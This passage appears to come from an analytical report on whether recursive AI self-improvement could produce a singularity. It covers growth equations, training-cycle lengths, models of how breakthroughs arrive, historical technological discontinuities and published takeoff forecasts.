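T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... is infinite.

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls it the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The second, the boundlessness condition, means that the gains raise capability above every finite level. The proof has three cases. If only finitely many rounds fit in before some date, and each adds a finite amount, capability is finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in but the gains add up to a finite total, capability never exceeds that total. If both conditions hold, capability passes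 every finite level within a finite time.

Any minimum generation time violates the first condition, however large the gains per round are. The gains don't need to grow, though. If the generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same amount in every round is sufficient, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round.

Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the division is. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, because its rounds take about 100.6 units of time in total, while the total for the first loop, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit.

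The theorem looks less reassuring once the numbers are worked out. If the first loop starts at A = 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds, and after the fourth, at time 2.1, it is above 10^600. The second loop has gained only about 516 by time 100, just before its singularity. The first loop has no singularity, but it would be far more dramatic for anyone living through it. A process that fails the theorem's conditions for reaching infinity can still pass any level of practical interest before one that meets them.

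A shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity either. In the example where the AI installs each day's breakthroughs together, the last step described contains about 83 doublings, or one every 17 minutes on average, but the generation time is still a day.

### Moravec's threshold

Moravec had found the same dividing line in smooth equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Humans add knowledge at a steady rate and computers add it in proportion to their speed, so

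dW/dt = 1 + V.

If speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge (V = W²), the solution is W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = 1.57. The squared relationship could arise if more knowledge brought both faster computers and more of them. Moravec was surprised to find the border between finite and infinite growth in this range, where he had expected growth to stay finite.

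He located it more closely four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, compared two equations, both starting from x = 1:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = e^(e^t − 1);

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)², which gives x = e^(t/(1−t)).

The first grows as a double exponential and is finite at every date. The second is infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.5 the first has reached 1.9 and the second 2.7, and at t = 0.9 the first has reached 4.3 and the second about 8,100. Moravec could multiply the first equation by a similar factor containing the logarithm of a logarithm, and then by another, without producing a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced one.

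A singularity through successive generations of machines requires the nth generation to be faster than the first by a factor of more than roughly n × log n × log log n and so on, which grows only slightly faster than the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured growth of dA/dt = A × log A, just below the threshold for a singularity. Ord recounts that Kurzweil found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

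When there is a minimum time between improvements, growth is usually faster than exponential but never infinite, a result that is rare without that minimum. For example, if dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in finite time, but if A² is added once per round and each round takes a fixed time, A grows as a double exponential.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that an explosion might instead go through four phases, if each round improves capability by a constant percentage:

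1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

The chain with a one-day delay shows the second and third phases. Speed grows by about 1 per cent a day at first and by nearly 10 per cent a day after five months, and then the growth rate stops rising. The change from one phase to the next is gradual, so a curve with a singularity could fit the early part of the second phase well and then fail as the delay began to limit the growth rate.

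The minimum generation time doesn't determine the level at which growth plateaus. Ord points out that growth might stop well below the highest possible intelligence. The best silicon chips may be far from the physical limits of computing, neural networks may not be the best way to use them, and the available training data may leave out much of what an AI system needs to learn. If each round added a fixed amount of capability instead of a fixed percentage, capability would grow linearly in the third phase.

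Ord stresses that none of this makes the process safe. If AI systems made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. AI capabilities could then advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies or governments could respond. This danger depends on how short the generation time becomes and how much each round of improvement adds, rather than on whether the mathematics produces a singularity.

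### What early measurements can tell us

Shrinking intervals cannot prove that a singularity is coming, because a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth. The chain with a one-day delay, for example, has no singularity. Suppose observers record its first two intervals, 10.1 and 9.3 days, and assume that each later interval will shrink by the same percentage. Their forecast for the fifth interval would be wrong by only about an hour, but they would also predict infinite speed after about 124 days.

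Measurements can also make an explosion look less likely than it is. A loop with weak returns now might have much stronger returns later, and the theorem places no condition on any particular round. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their test for self-sustaining acceleration, as evidence for a singularity but not proof. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. The limits on generation time may be the most useful to study, since engineers can examine the steps in a training run without knowing the returns to research a hundred rounds from now.

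### How far training runs can shrink

Eth and Davidson considered the same delay in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that it would probably postpone an explosion, not prevent it. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. If each training run takes k times as long as the previous one, with k below 1, then infinitely many runs take

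first run ÷ (1 − k).

Training meets the Zeno condition if each run takes a fixed fraction k of the time the previous run took, so that infinitely many runs would fit in a finite time. With a first run of two months, the total is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75.

The company has to give up some capability to shorten its runs. Eth and Davidson say that r must stay above 1 while k stays below 1, and they accept that this may be impossible. Ord adds that training times would eventually reach a minimum. He is surely right, but the minimum might come late enough to make little difference. If k is 0.75 and no run can take less than a week, the company would complete eight runs in a little over seven months, almost exactly as it would without the limit, and could then train a new system every week.

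Retraining slows acceleration even before any such minimum applies. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, an AI company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The total rises from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, the total rises from one to two.

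Davidson's second answer comes from a simulation that starts when AI systems take over the research, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuously retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before simulated capability becomes infinite. The rows with faster acceleration also assume a shorter first doubling.

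| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining doubles or triples the time acceleration takes in the simulation, compared with adding a fifth in the first calculation. The first calculation assumes that training runs have already shortened as research gradually sped up, while the simulation starts with long runs and a sudden jump in research speed. A gradual transition would therefore give companies time to remove much of the retraining delay in advance. Both calculations let this delay shrink without limit, so they show how long acceleration might take but do not answer Ord's objection to a singularity.

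Some improvements need no new training run. Davidson mentions better prompts, better tool use, and ways to make a finished model run faster. These could keep progress going between training runs, though Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply to them too. If each model can be improved this way only a few times, the longer training loop still determines how fast progress is over a year or more.

### A reproduction number for AI research

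Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the question of whether gains build on each other from the question of how fast they do so. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to say how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev's version for AI research is

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. This R is not the accumulated research in Roth's model. In Jones's equation with AI labour on a fixed stock of chips, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals the returns parameter r when χ is 1.

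The delay, τ, limits how fast gains can grow, although it does not appear in the formula for R. However much research a laboratory does, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most about R in each period of length τ. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can double at most every six months. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially. A 10 per cent lead in efficiency could become 21 per cent after six months and 46 per cent after a year.

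Burtsev illustrates the model with invented scenarios in which the delay is always six months. He sets one threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and a higher one for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. Progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit, so R rises to a peak and then falls.

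| Strength of feedback (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

In the second row R never exceeds 1, but feedback still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. In the last row, the step from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, less than the six-month delay. The model therefore reaches ASI before AGI-level systems have had any effect on research, using only gains from earlier systems. A delay rules out infinite speed but does not guarantee that people will have even one full cycle to react. The size of this effect depends on values of a that nobody has measured, as Burtsev acknowledges.

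The reproduction number can also exceed 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.6 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Measuring only one company's loop could therefore miss the acceleration. The relevant delay would also include the time ideas take to spread between companies, which Burtsev sets at about four months to a year in his scenarios.

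### Current training and release cycles

There is little public evidence on actual generation times. In March 2025, Davidson put the training time for a leading AI system at about three months and the gap between new frontier models at one to two years. Training was then about an eighth to a quarter of the cycle, so even instant training would have left most of the delay unless research also sped up. These figures are too old to show how long a cycle takes in late 2026.

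Gaps between releases are also imperfect measures of generation time. A company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, which makes the loop shorter than the gap between releases. Two releases may also share the same pretrained model, so the gap between them doesn't measure how long pretraining takes. Research and training overlap too, because staff can look for better algorithms while the next model is training.

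The length of a training run is partly a business decision. Eth and Davidson note that companies weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power and how fast they expect that price to fall. If progress made models outdated within weeks, companies would have a strong reason to accept shorter runs. The three-month figure therefore reflects what suited companies in 2025, not the shortest time in which they could train a useful successor.

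Burtsev assumed the six-month delay rather than measuring it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later phase in which models learn by trial and error from tasks with checkable answers. Separate figures would help because the two phases could get shorter at different rates, and the slower one may determine how soon the next system is ready.

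## Many small advances or a few large ones

A laboratory that could train a new system every week would still need new ideas to put into it. In the chains worked through so far, each idea arrives after a set number of days. Real discoveries arrive less regularly, and how much this matters depends on whether progress consists of many small advances or a few large ones.

### Breakthroughs at random intervals

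*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, models innovations as arriving at random, in a Poisson process. Each innovation multiplies productivity by a fixed factor. For a given number of researchers, the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same whether the last one came yesterday or ten years ago. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of breakthroughs.

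Suppose AI developers need two more breakthroughs, one after the other, and breakthroughs arrive on average once every five years. The average wait for both is 10 years, with a standard deviation of 7. There is a 12 per cent chance that both come within three years and a 9 per cent chance that they take more than twenty. If AI systems raise the arrival rate tenfold, the average falls to 1 year and the standard deviation to 0.7.

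This speed-up assumes that the rate of breakthroughs rises in proportion to research effort. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make breakthroughs only 3.2 times as often, and the average wait is 3.2 years. If the rate does rise tenfold but each breakthrough also needs a year of training and testing that nobody can shorten, the average wait is 3 years.

A hundred breakthroughs at ten a year also take 10 years on average, but with a standard deviation of only 1 year. Someone who expects many small advances can therefore forecast a date much more confidently than someone who expects two large ones. Progress from year to year is also more predictable when it comes from many small advances. In the table, algorithmic efficiency triples each year on average, and only the size of the breakthroughs differs.

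| Gain from each breakthrough | Average number per year | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 62% | 24% |
| 100 times | 0.24 | 79% | 49% |

If each breakthrough brings a tenfold gain, three years often pass without one. Such a gap doesn't mean that progress has stopped, and a sudden tenfold gain is equally weak evidence that it has sped up.

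Randomness also makes the end date of a self-accelerating chain uncertain. If the intervals in Alexander's chain are random but have the same averages as before, the chain still ends after 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 22 days. If instead the first breakthrough takes 50 days on average and each one doubles the AI's speed, the chain also ends after 100 days on average, but the standard deviation is 58 days. In about one case in seven, the first breakthrough alone takes more than 100 days.

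### Research as a search for better ideas

Aghion and Howitt fixed the gain from each innovation in advance. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum instead derived it from a model of search. In a simple version, each research attempt produces an idea of random quality, which is useful only if it is better than the best one so far.

Suppose the chance that an idea has a quality above q is q^(−k), for any q above 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and a lower k means that outstanding ideas are more common. After n attempts, the best idea should be roughly at the level that one attempt in n exceeds:

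n × q^(−k) = 1, so q = n^(1/k).

After a hundred attempts, the best quality is about 100 if k is 1, 10 if k is 2 and 3.2 if k is 4. Each doubling of attempts doubles the best quality 1/k times, so the returns parameter r is 1/k.

In Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, ideas get harder to find because earlier anglers have taken the easy fish. In the search model, they get harder to find even though nothing runs out. The thousandth attempt is as likely to produce a good idea as the first, but it has only a one in a thousand chance of beating all 999 before it. New records therefore take more and more attempts, but the improvements don't get smaller in percentage terms. If k is 1, half of all new records are at least double the previous one, however high it was.

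An explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires r above 1, and therefore k below 1. This is a demanding condition, because a Pareto distribution with k below 1 has no finite average, and the single best idea accounts for a sizeable share of the total value of all ideas, however many there are. The central estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, would imply a k of about 0.7.

If idea quality follows an exponential distribution, very good ideas are much rarer, and the quality of the best idea grows only as the logarithm of the number of attempts. This is the most pessimistic rule Roth tried. But the result depends on the scale used to measure quality, because if the logarithm of efficiency has an exponential distribution, efficiency itself has a Pareto distribution.

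The simple version keeps one best idea, while a real AI system combines many. Suppose a system has two independent components and its efficiency is the product of their qualities. Doubling the attempts on both then yields 2/k doublings of efficiency, so r is twice as high. A discovery may also make it possible to try new kinds of ideas. But a better component may not be able to make up for a worse one, in which case the worse one limits the whole system.

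### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the size of innovations in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson held that technology improves mainly through a great many small innovations, most of them useful only in a particular setting. Many firms make them and copy or buy them from one another, so no firm gets far ahead. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter much more. His main evidence was that human brains are biologically similar to chimpanzee brains but far more capable. If the difference comes from a few changes, a single project might find the equivalent changes for AI and get far ahead of everyone else.

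Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a third position in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build AI that can do research, someone will build a mediocre version before anyone builds an excellent one, and the mediocre version will already be changing the world. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, gives these summaries of the three positions.

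| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | yes | yes | no |
| Sudden jump in capability without self-improvement | yes | no | no |
| Growth of the economy afterwards | ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | ever faster, after doublings that take about a year | doubles every few weeks or months |
| Advanced AI spread over many projects | no | yes | yes |

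Hanson's "no" in the first row is compatible with an economy that doubles within months. Someone who expects small innovations can therefore also expect fast growth. Christiano, for example, expects an explosion without any single large step.

Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for technological ability. Once technological ability began to help with survival and reproduction, it rose quickly because evolution had not selected for it before. AI companies already spend heavily on making their systems more capable, so they should have fewer easy gains left to find.

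Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this assumes the profitable route to advanced AI is widely known, when institutions often overlook valuable opportunities. The essay *Foom and Doom 1*, which argues that a far more powerful approach may remain undiscovered, cites wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as inventions that people could have made years earlier. It concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with very large profits at stake. This favours Christiano, since few technologies have ever attracted more investment than AI.

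The last step in a project can also bring a large jump in capability without being a large discovery. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls a part without which the rest of a system does little a "missing gear". Its example is emulating a whole human brain on a computer, where someone who had completed 99 per cent of the work would have far less than 99 per cent of the capability. A similar issue came up in the 2021 discussion, where Rob Bensinger argued that physics determined how destructive the first nuclear bomb would be, whatever the record of earlier inventions. Rohin Shah answered that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, and that he saw no comparable reason to expect a jump in AI. Their disagreement depends on whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

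In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough to produce software with human-level intelligence, because it would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. In their view, that understanding depends on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and each layer of a complex natural system tends to reveal further complexity beneath it. We therefore cannot predict when such software will exist from smooth improvements in hardware.

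The objection counts against predicting precise dates but not against predicting early ones, because breakthroughs that follow a Poisson process arrive at random times and can still arrive quickly. The objection's premise about cognition has held up badly, since language models have acquired many abilities that people once thought would need a theory of the mind, and their developers had no such theory. This is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that progress would depend on insight into how minds work.

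### Counting the insights

If progress depends on discrete insights, one could try to count those already found and estimate how many remain. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a timeline model this way. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's explanation that the model assumes AI progresses through "fundamental advances in our understanding" that raise capability without using more resources.

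Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a model by the Median Group. The group listed discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text and other sequences, and fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or uses a Pareto distribution for that share. The model gives transformative AI a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000.

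The late median comes almost entirely from the Pareto distribution. Suppose the total number of insights needed exceeds x times the number already found with probability x^(−c). If the count starts in 1945 and the forecast in 2019, a c of 0.22 reproduces all three probabilities to within about one percentage point. With a c of 1, which is no less reasonable, the probability is 30 per cent by 2050 and 52 per cent by 2100. We can estimate how fast insights arrive from the list of past discoveries, but not how many more are needed.

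Epoch AI adds that insights will come more slowly than the straight line implies if researchers have already found the easy ones, and faster if investment in research keeps growing. The Epoch staff gave this model a weight of 3 per cent among the five they compared. The line is even less reliable for an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that AI systems never speed up the search. If insights came ten times as fast, those expected between 2019 and 2100 would take about eight years.

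*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* makes a cruder estimate. It suggests that AI has had three major paradigms (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many sizeable breakthroughs. On this basis, "few" remaining breakthroughs would mean up to nine, an intermediate number 10 to 100, and a huge number more than 100. Thirty breakthroughs in the 65 years from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, would be one every 2.2 years. The table shows how long different numbers of breakthroughs would take at that rate if they arrived at random.

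| Breakthroughs still needed | Average time at the past rate | Standard deviation | Average time at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 3 years | 5 months |
| 9 | 20 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 30 | 65 years | 12 years | 6.5 years |
| 100 | 217 years | 22 years | 22 years |

The project had not settled on a definition of a fundamental breakthrough, and for simplicity it assumed that all breakthroughs are about the same size. Splitting each one into three smaller ones would triple both the past count and the number remaining but leave the average times unchanged. However, people who disagree about the number remaining may be counting breakthroughs of different sizes.

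### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Historical records can help show how often technology advances in large steps. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for points where a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its previous trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

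*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large (more than 100 years) and robust (a clear break from a well-established trend). Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of messages.

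On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Chess programs made no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the boom in deep learning, also made no jump of that size compared with the previous two years of results in the same image-recognition contest.

AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, many from social media readers, rather than from a random sample of trends, so its figures are more like an upper limit on how common such jumps are. The result also depends on which curve one expects. The size of British warships made 17 jumps of more than ten years across two measures between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one expects a curve that heads for infinity. An intelligence explosion could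 likewise count as a series of jumps or as a smooth continuation, depending on the trend before it.

In *A Prior for Technological Discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged from brief reading that 19 had made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him. He guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of those as large and robust, which gives roughly 10 per cent of technologies. For a technology that has such a jump at all, he put the chance at about 1 per cent per year.

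His judgements were probably generous. Of the eight technologies that both he and AI Impacts had looked at, he thought nearly all had made big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. For AI he raised the estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump, at about 2 per cent a year, and said he had not done this "in a principled way". He also noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research.

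One reader objected that any invention looks continuous in hindsight if you dig up enough records. Shipbuilding had progressed steadily, but the Aztecs still met large ships all at once. The warning is fair, since history can show whether engineers improved a technology in small or large steps, but people outside the field may be surprised either way.

### Kokotajlo's simulation

Counting past breakthroughs ignores how one discovery makes others possible. Daniel Kokotajlo's computer model, *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, includes this effect. A simulated civilisation works on research projects that each require a random list of tasks. Finishing a project lets the civilisation do some new kinds of task and may speed up some old ones.

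The model includes diminishing returns. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks, and the civilisation finishes the easy ones first. Each finished project also yields a random new speed for some tasks, which helps only if it beats the best speed so far, as in Kortum's search model. But finished projects also speed up later ones and bring new, possibly easy, projects within reach.

In most runs, the number of finished projects grew at a rate between exponential and faster than exponential. Sometimes it grew at a steady exponential rate for a long time and then shot up almost vertically. Progress occasionally stalled early on, but Kokotajlo never saw it stall after a period of steady growth. The share of tasks that research had sped up rose in small jumps along a roughly straight line from 0 to 100 per cent, even in runs where the number of finished projects exploded.

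The explosions appeared even when the civilisation always worked on 100 projects at a time, instead of increasing its research effort as it grew. They also appeared when Kokotajlo made a substantial share of tasks impossible for technology to improve. Both results surprised him. He had expected fixed effort to slow progress a lot, and a fixed share of unimprovable tasks is what limits growth in the model by Aghion and his colleagues.

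Kokotajlo worried that the results depended on the random distributions he had chosen, which were mostly exponential. This choice matters in the search model. If the time a task takes has an exponential distribution, the shortest of n times is about 1/n, so speed grows in proportion to n. That corresponds to an r of 1, which is at the threshold, so a steady supply of new projects could push growth over it. If the speeds themselves have an exponential distribution, the best speed grows only as the logarithm of n, and an explosion is much harder to get.

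One commenter on the simulation said that it mainly shows how often an arbitrary system grows without limit, and that it has no time scale to indicate whether the tasks run out next year or in 100,000 years. Another pointed out that no single project in it can make all the others easy, which rules out Yudkowsky's deep insight by assumption. A third thought the curves looked like the history of world output and supported Christiano, since progress became very fast without a sudden break. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with the third. He had made only a handful of runs and had not compared them systematically, so the simulation demonstrates that many small advances can produce an explosion, but not that they probably would.

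### The transformer's share of progress

More direct evidence comes from experiments on AI itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of gains in language models' training efficiency. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern language model, replaced its newer features with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

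Most of the newer features made little difference. A better activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning improved efficiency by less than 5 per cent. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.4-fold brought between 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold when combined, depending on how the team compared the models. All the tested changes that work equally well at every scale together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

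Two innovations behaved differently, because their benefit grew with the amount of computing power. The larger was the transformer, the network design that replaced the LSTM in language models after 2017. The smaller was a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers should train smaller models on more text for the same computing budget. At the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the gains were:

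- 352-fold from the change to the transformer;
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rebalancing;
- 2.6-fold from everything else that they measured.

Together these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of that gain, and the two scale-dependent innovations together account for 88 per cent. The gain is much smaller at small scales, perhaps 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 calculations.

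These figures support the view that a few large advances matter most, but the team could afford only small experiments. The 352-fold gain is therefore an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The team did not test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The study also does not cover the reasoning models that appeared from 2024.

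Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers, one feature always halves the computing power they need. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same performance grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A measured trend in algorithmic efficiency can therefore continue for years without any new discoveries, as long as training runs keep getting bigger.

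This helps explain how Hanson and Yudkowsky could both find support in the same history. The transformer was a single discovery, but its benefits arrived gradually as companies bought more chips. Smooth progress is therefore poor evidence that innovations are small.

### How many breakthroughs are still missing

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, named several missing breakthroughs in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists four: understanding language and common sense, learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering useful levels of abstraction for planning, and deciding what to think about next. Few people would now include language. Much of the progress on it came from scaling up the transformer, which already existed when Russell's book came out. A capability that seems to need a conceptual breakthrough may therefore need only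 more computing power.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. They answered before the models of 2026 existed, and the question did not ask how many new ideas would be needed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

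Scott Alexander answers such sceptics in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). By his account, LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Each view implies at least one discovery about as important as the transformer or deep learning itself, and Alexander asks how long that would take.

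He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

T ÷ (T + t).

Alexander reasons that because the transformer appeared nine years ago, there is a 25 per cent chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For a discovery on the scale of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the times are about five and sixteen years. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

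Lindy's law has a much longer tail than a Poisson process. With a median wait of nine years, it gives a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than fifty years, compared with 2 per cent for Poisson arrivals. Its formula is the one that reproduces the Median Group's results, but with c set to 1 instead of 0.22.

Alexander's list of landmarks shows how rough the rule is. On that list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the rule would have given a median wait of nine more years, but the actual wait was 34. The later gaps are only seven, five and two years, but recent entries such as chatbots and step-by-step reasoning may look as important as deep learning partly because they are recent. Alexander thinks the rule overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers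 has grown so quickly and AI systems are starting to help. Growth in research does shorten the wait, but some of that growth may only offset ideas getting harder to find.

He also argues that a new paradigm would spread faster than the last one. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, but they now have the chips. If the new approach had an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer did, companies could get most of the benefit in their first large training runs instead of over many years. That would be close to the sudden jump Yudkowsky expects. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an approach might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing methods, in small tests, so someone would have to risk a lot of computing power on it before knowing that it worked.

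## The rates that published forecasts assume

Several forecasters have estimated these quantities. They largely agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much research speeds up when AI systems take it over, whether it then keeps speeding up, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Most of them measure progress in effective computing power, which counts a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency as ten times as many chips. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or about 3.3 doublings.

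### Aschenbrenner's decade in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early forecast in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, and that a leading company's chips could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers. Leading laboratories had a few hundred researchers at the time.

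He assumed that about a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency was rising by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold speedup would raise it by five orders of magnitude in one year. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

In Jones's equation, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in labour means a λ of only 1/6, so Aschenbrenner's forecast is more cautious than the size of the workforce he assumed suggests. He discounted the extra labour this steeply mainly because he considered limited computing power the most important bottleneck. His colleagues in AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also expected AI researchers to learn more from small experiments and to develop better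 intuitions about which ideas would work.

Aschenbrenner accepted that ideas get harder to find, but called it a "knife-edge assumption" that the extra effort would be just enough to keep the pace constant. He argued that such a large increase in effort would outweigh diminishing returns for several orders of magnitude. His numbers support this. With a λ of 1/6 and an r of 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5 per cent longer than the last, so five orders of magnitude take about a year and a half instead of one year. The forecast therefore depends much more on the tenfold speed-up, which is a judgement, than on r.

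The objection he found perhaps most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort is so valuable. One plausible reason is that academics lack the companies' chips, which would support the view that experiments are the main limit on progress.

Aschenbrenner also thought the last 10 per cent of a researcher's job might be hard to automate. He expected this to cause a delay of at most a couple of years, with the tenfold pace arriving by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

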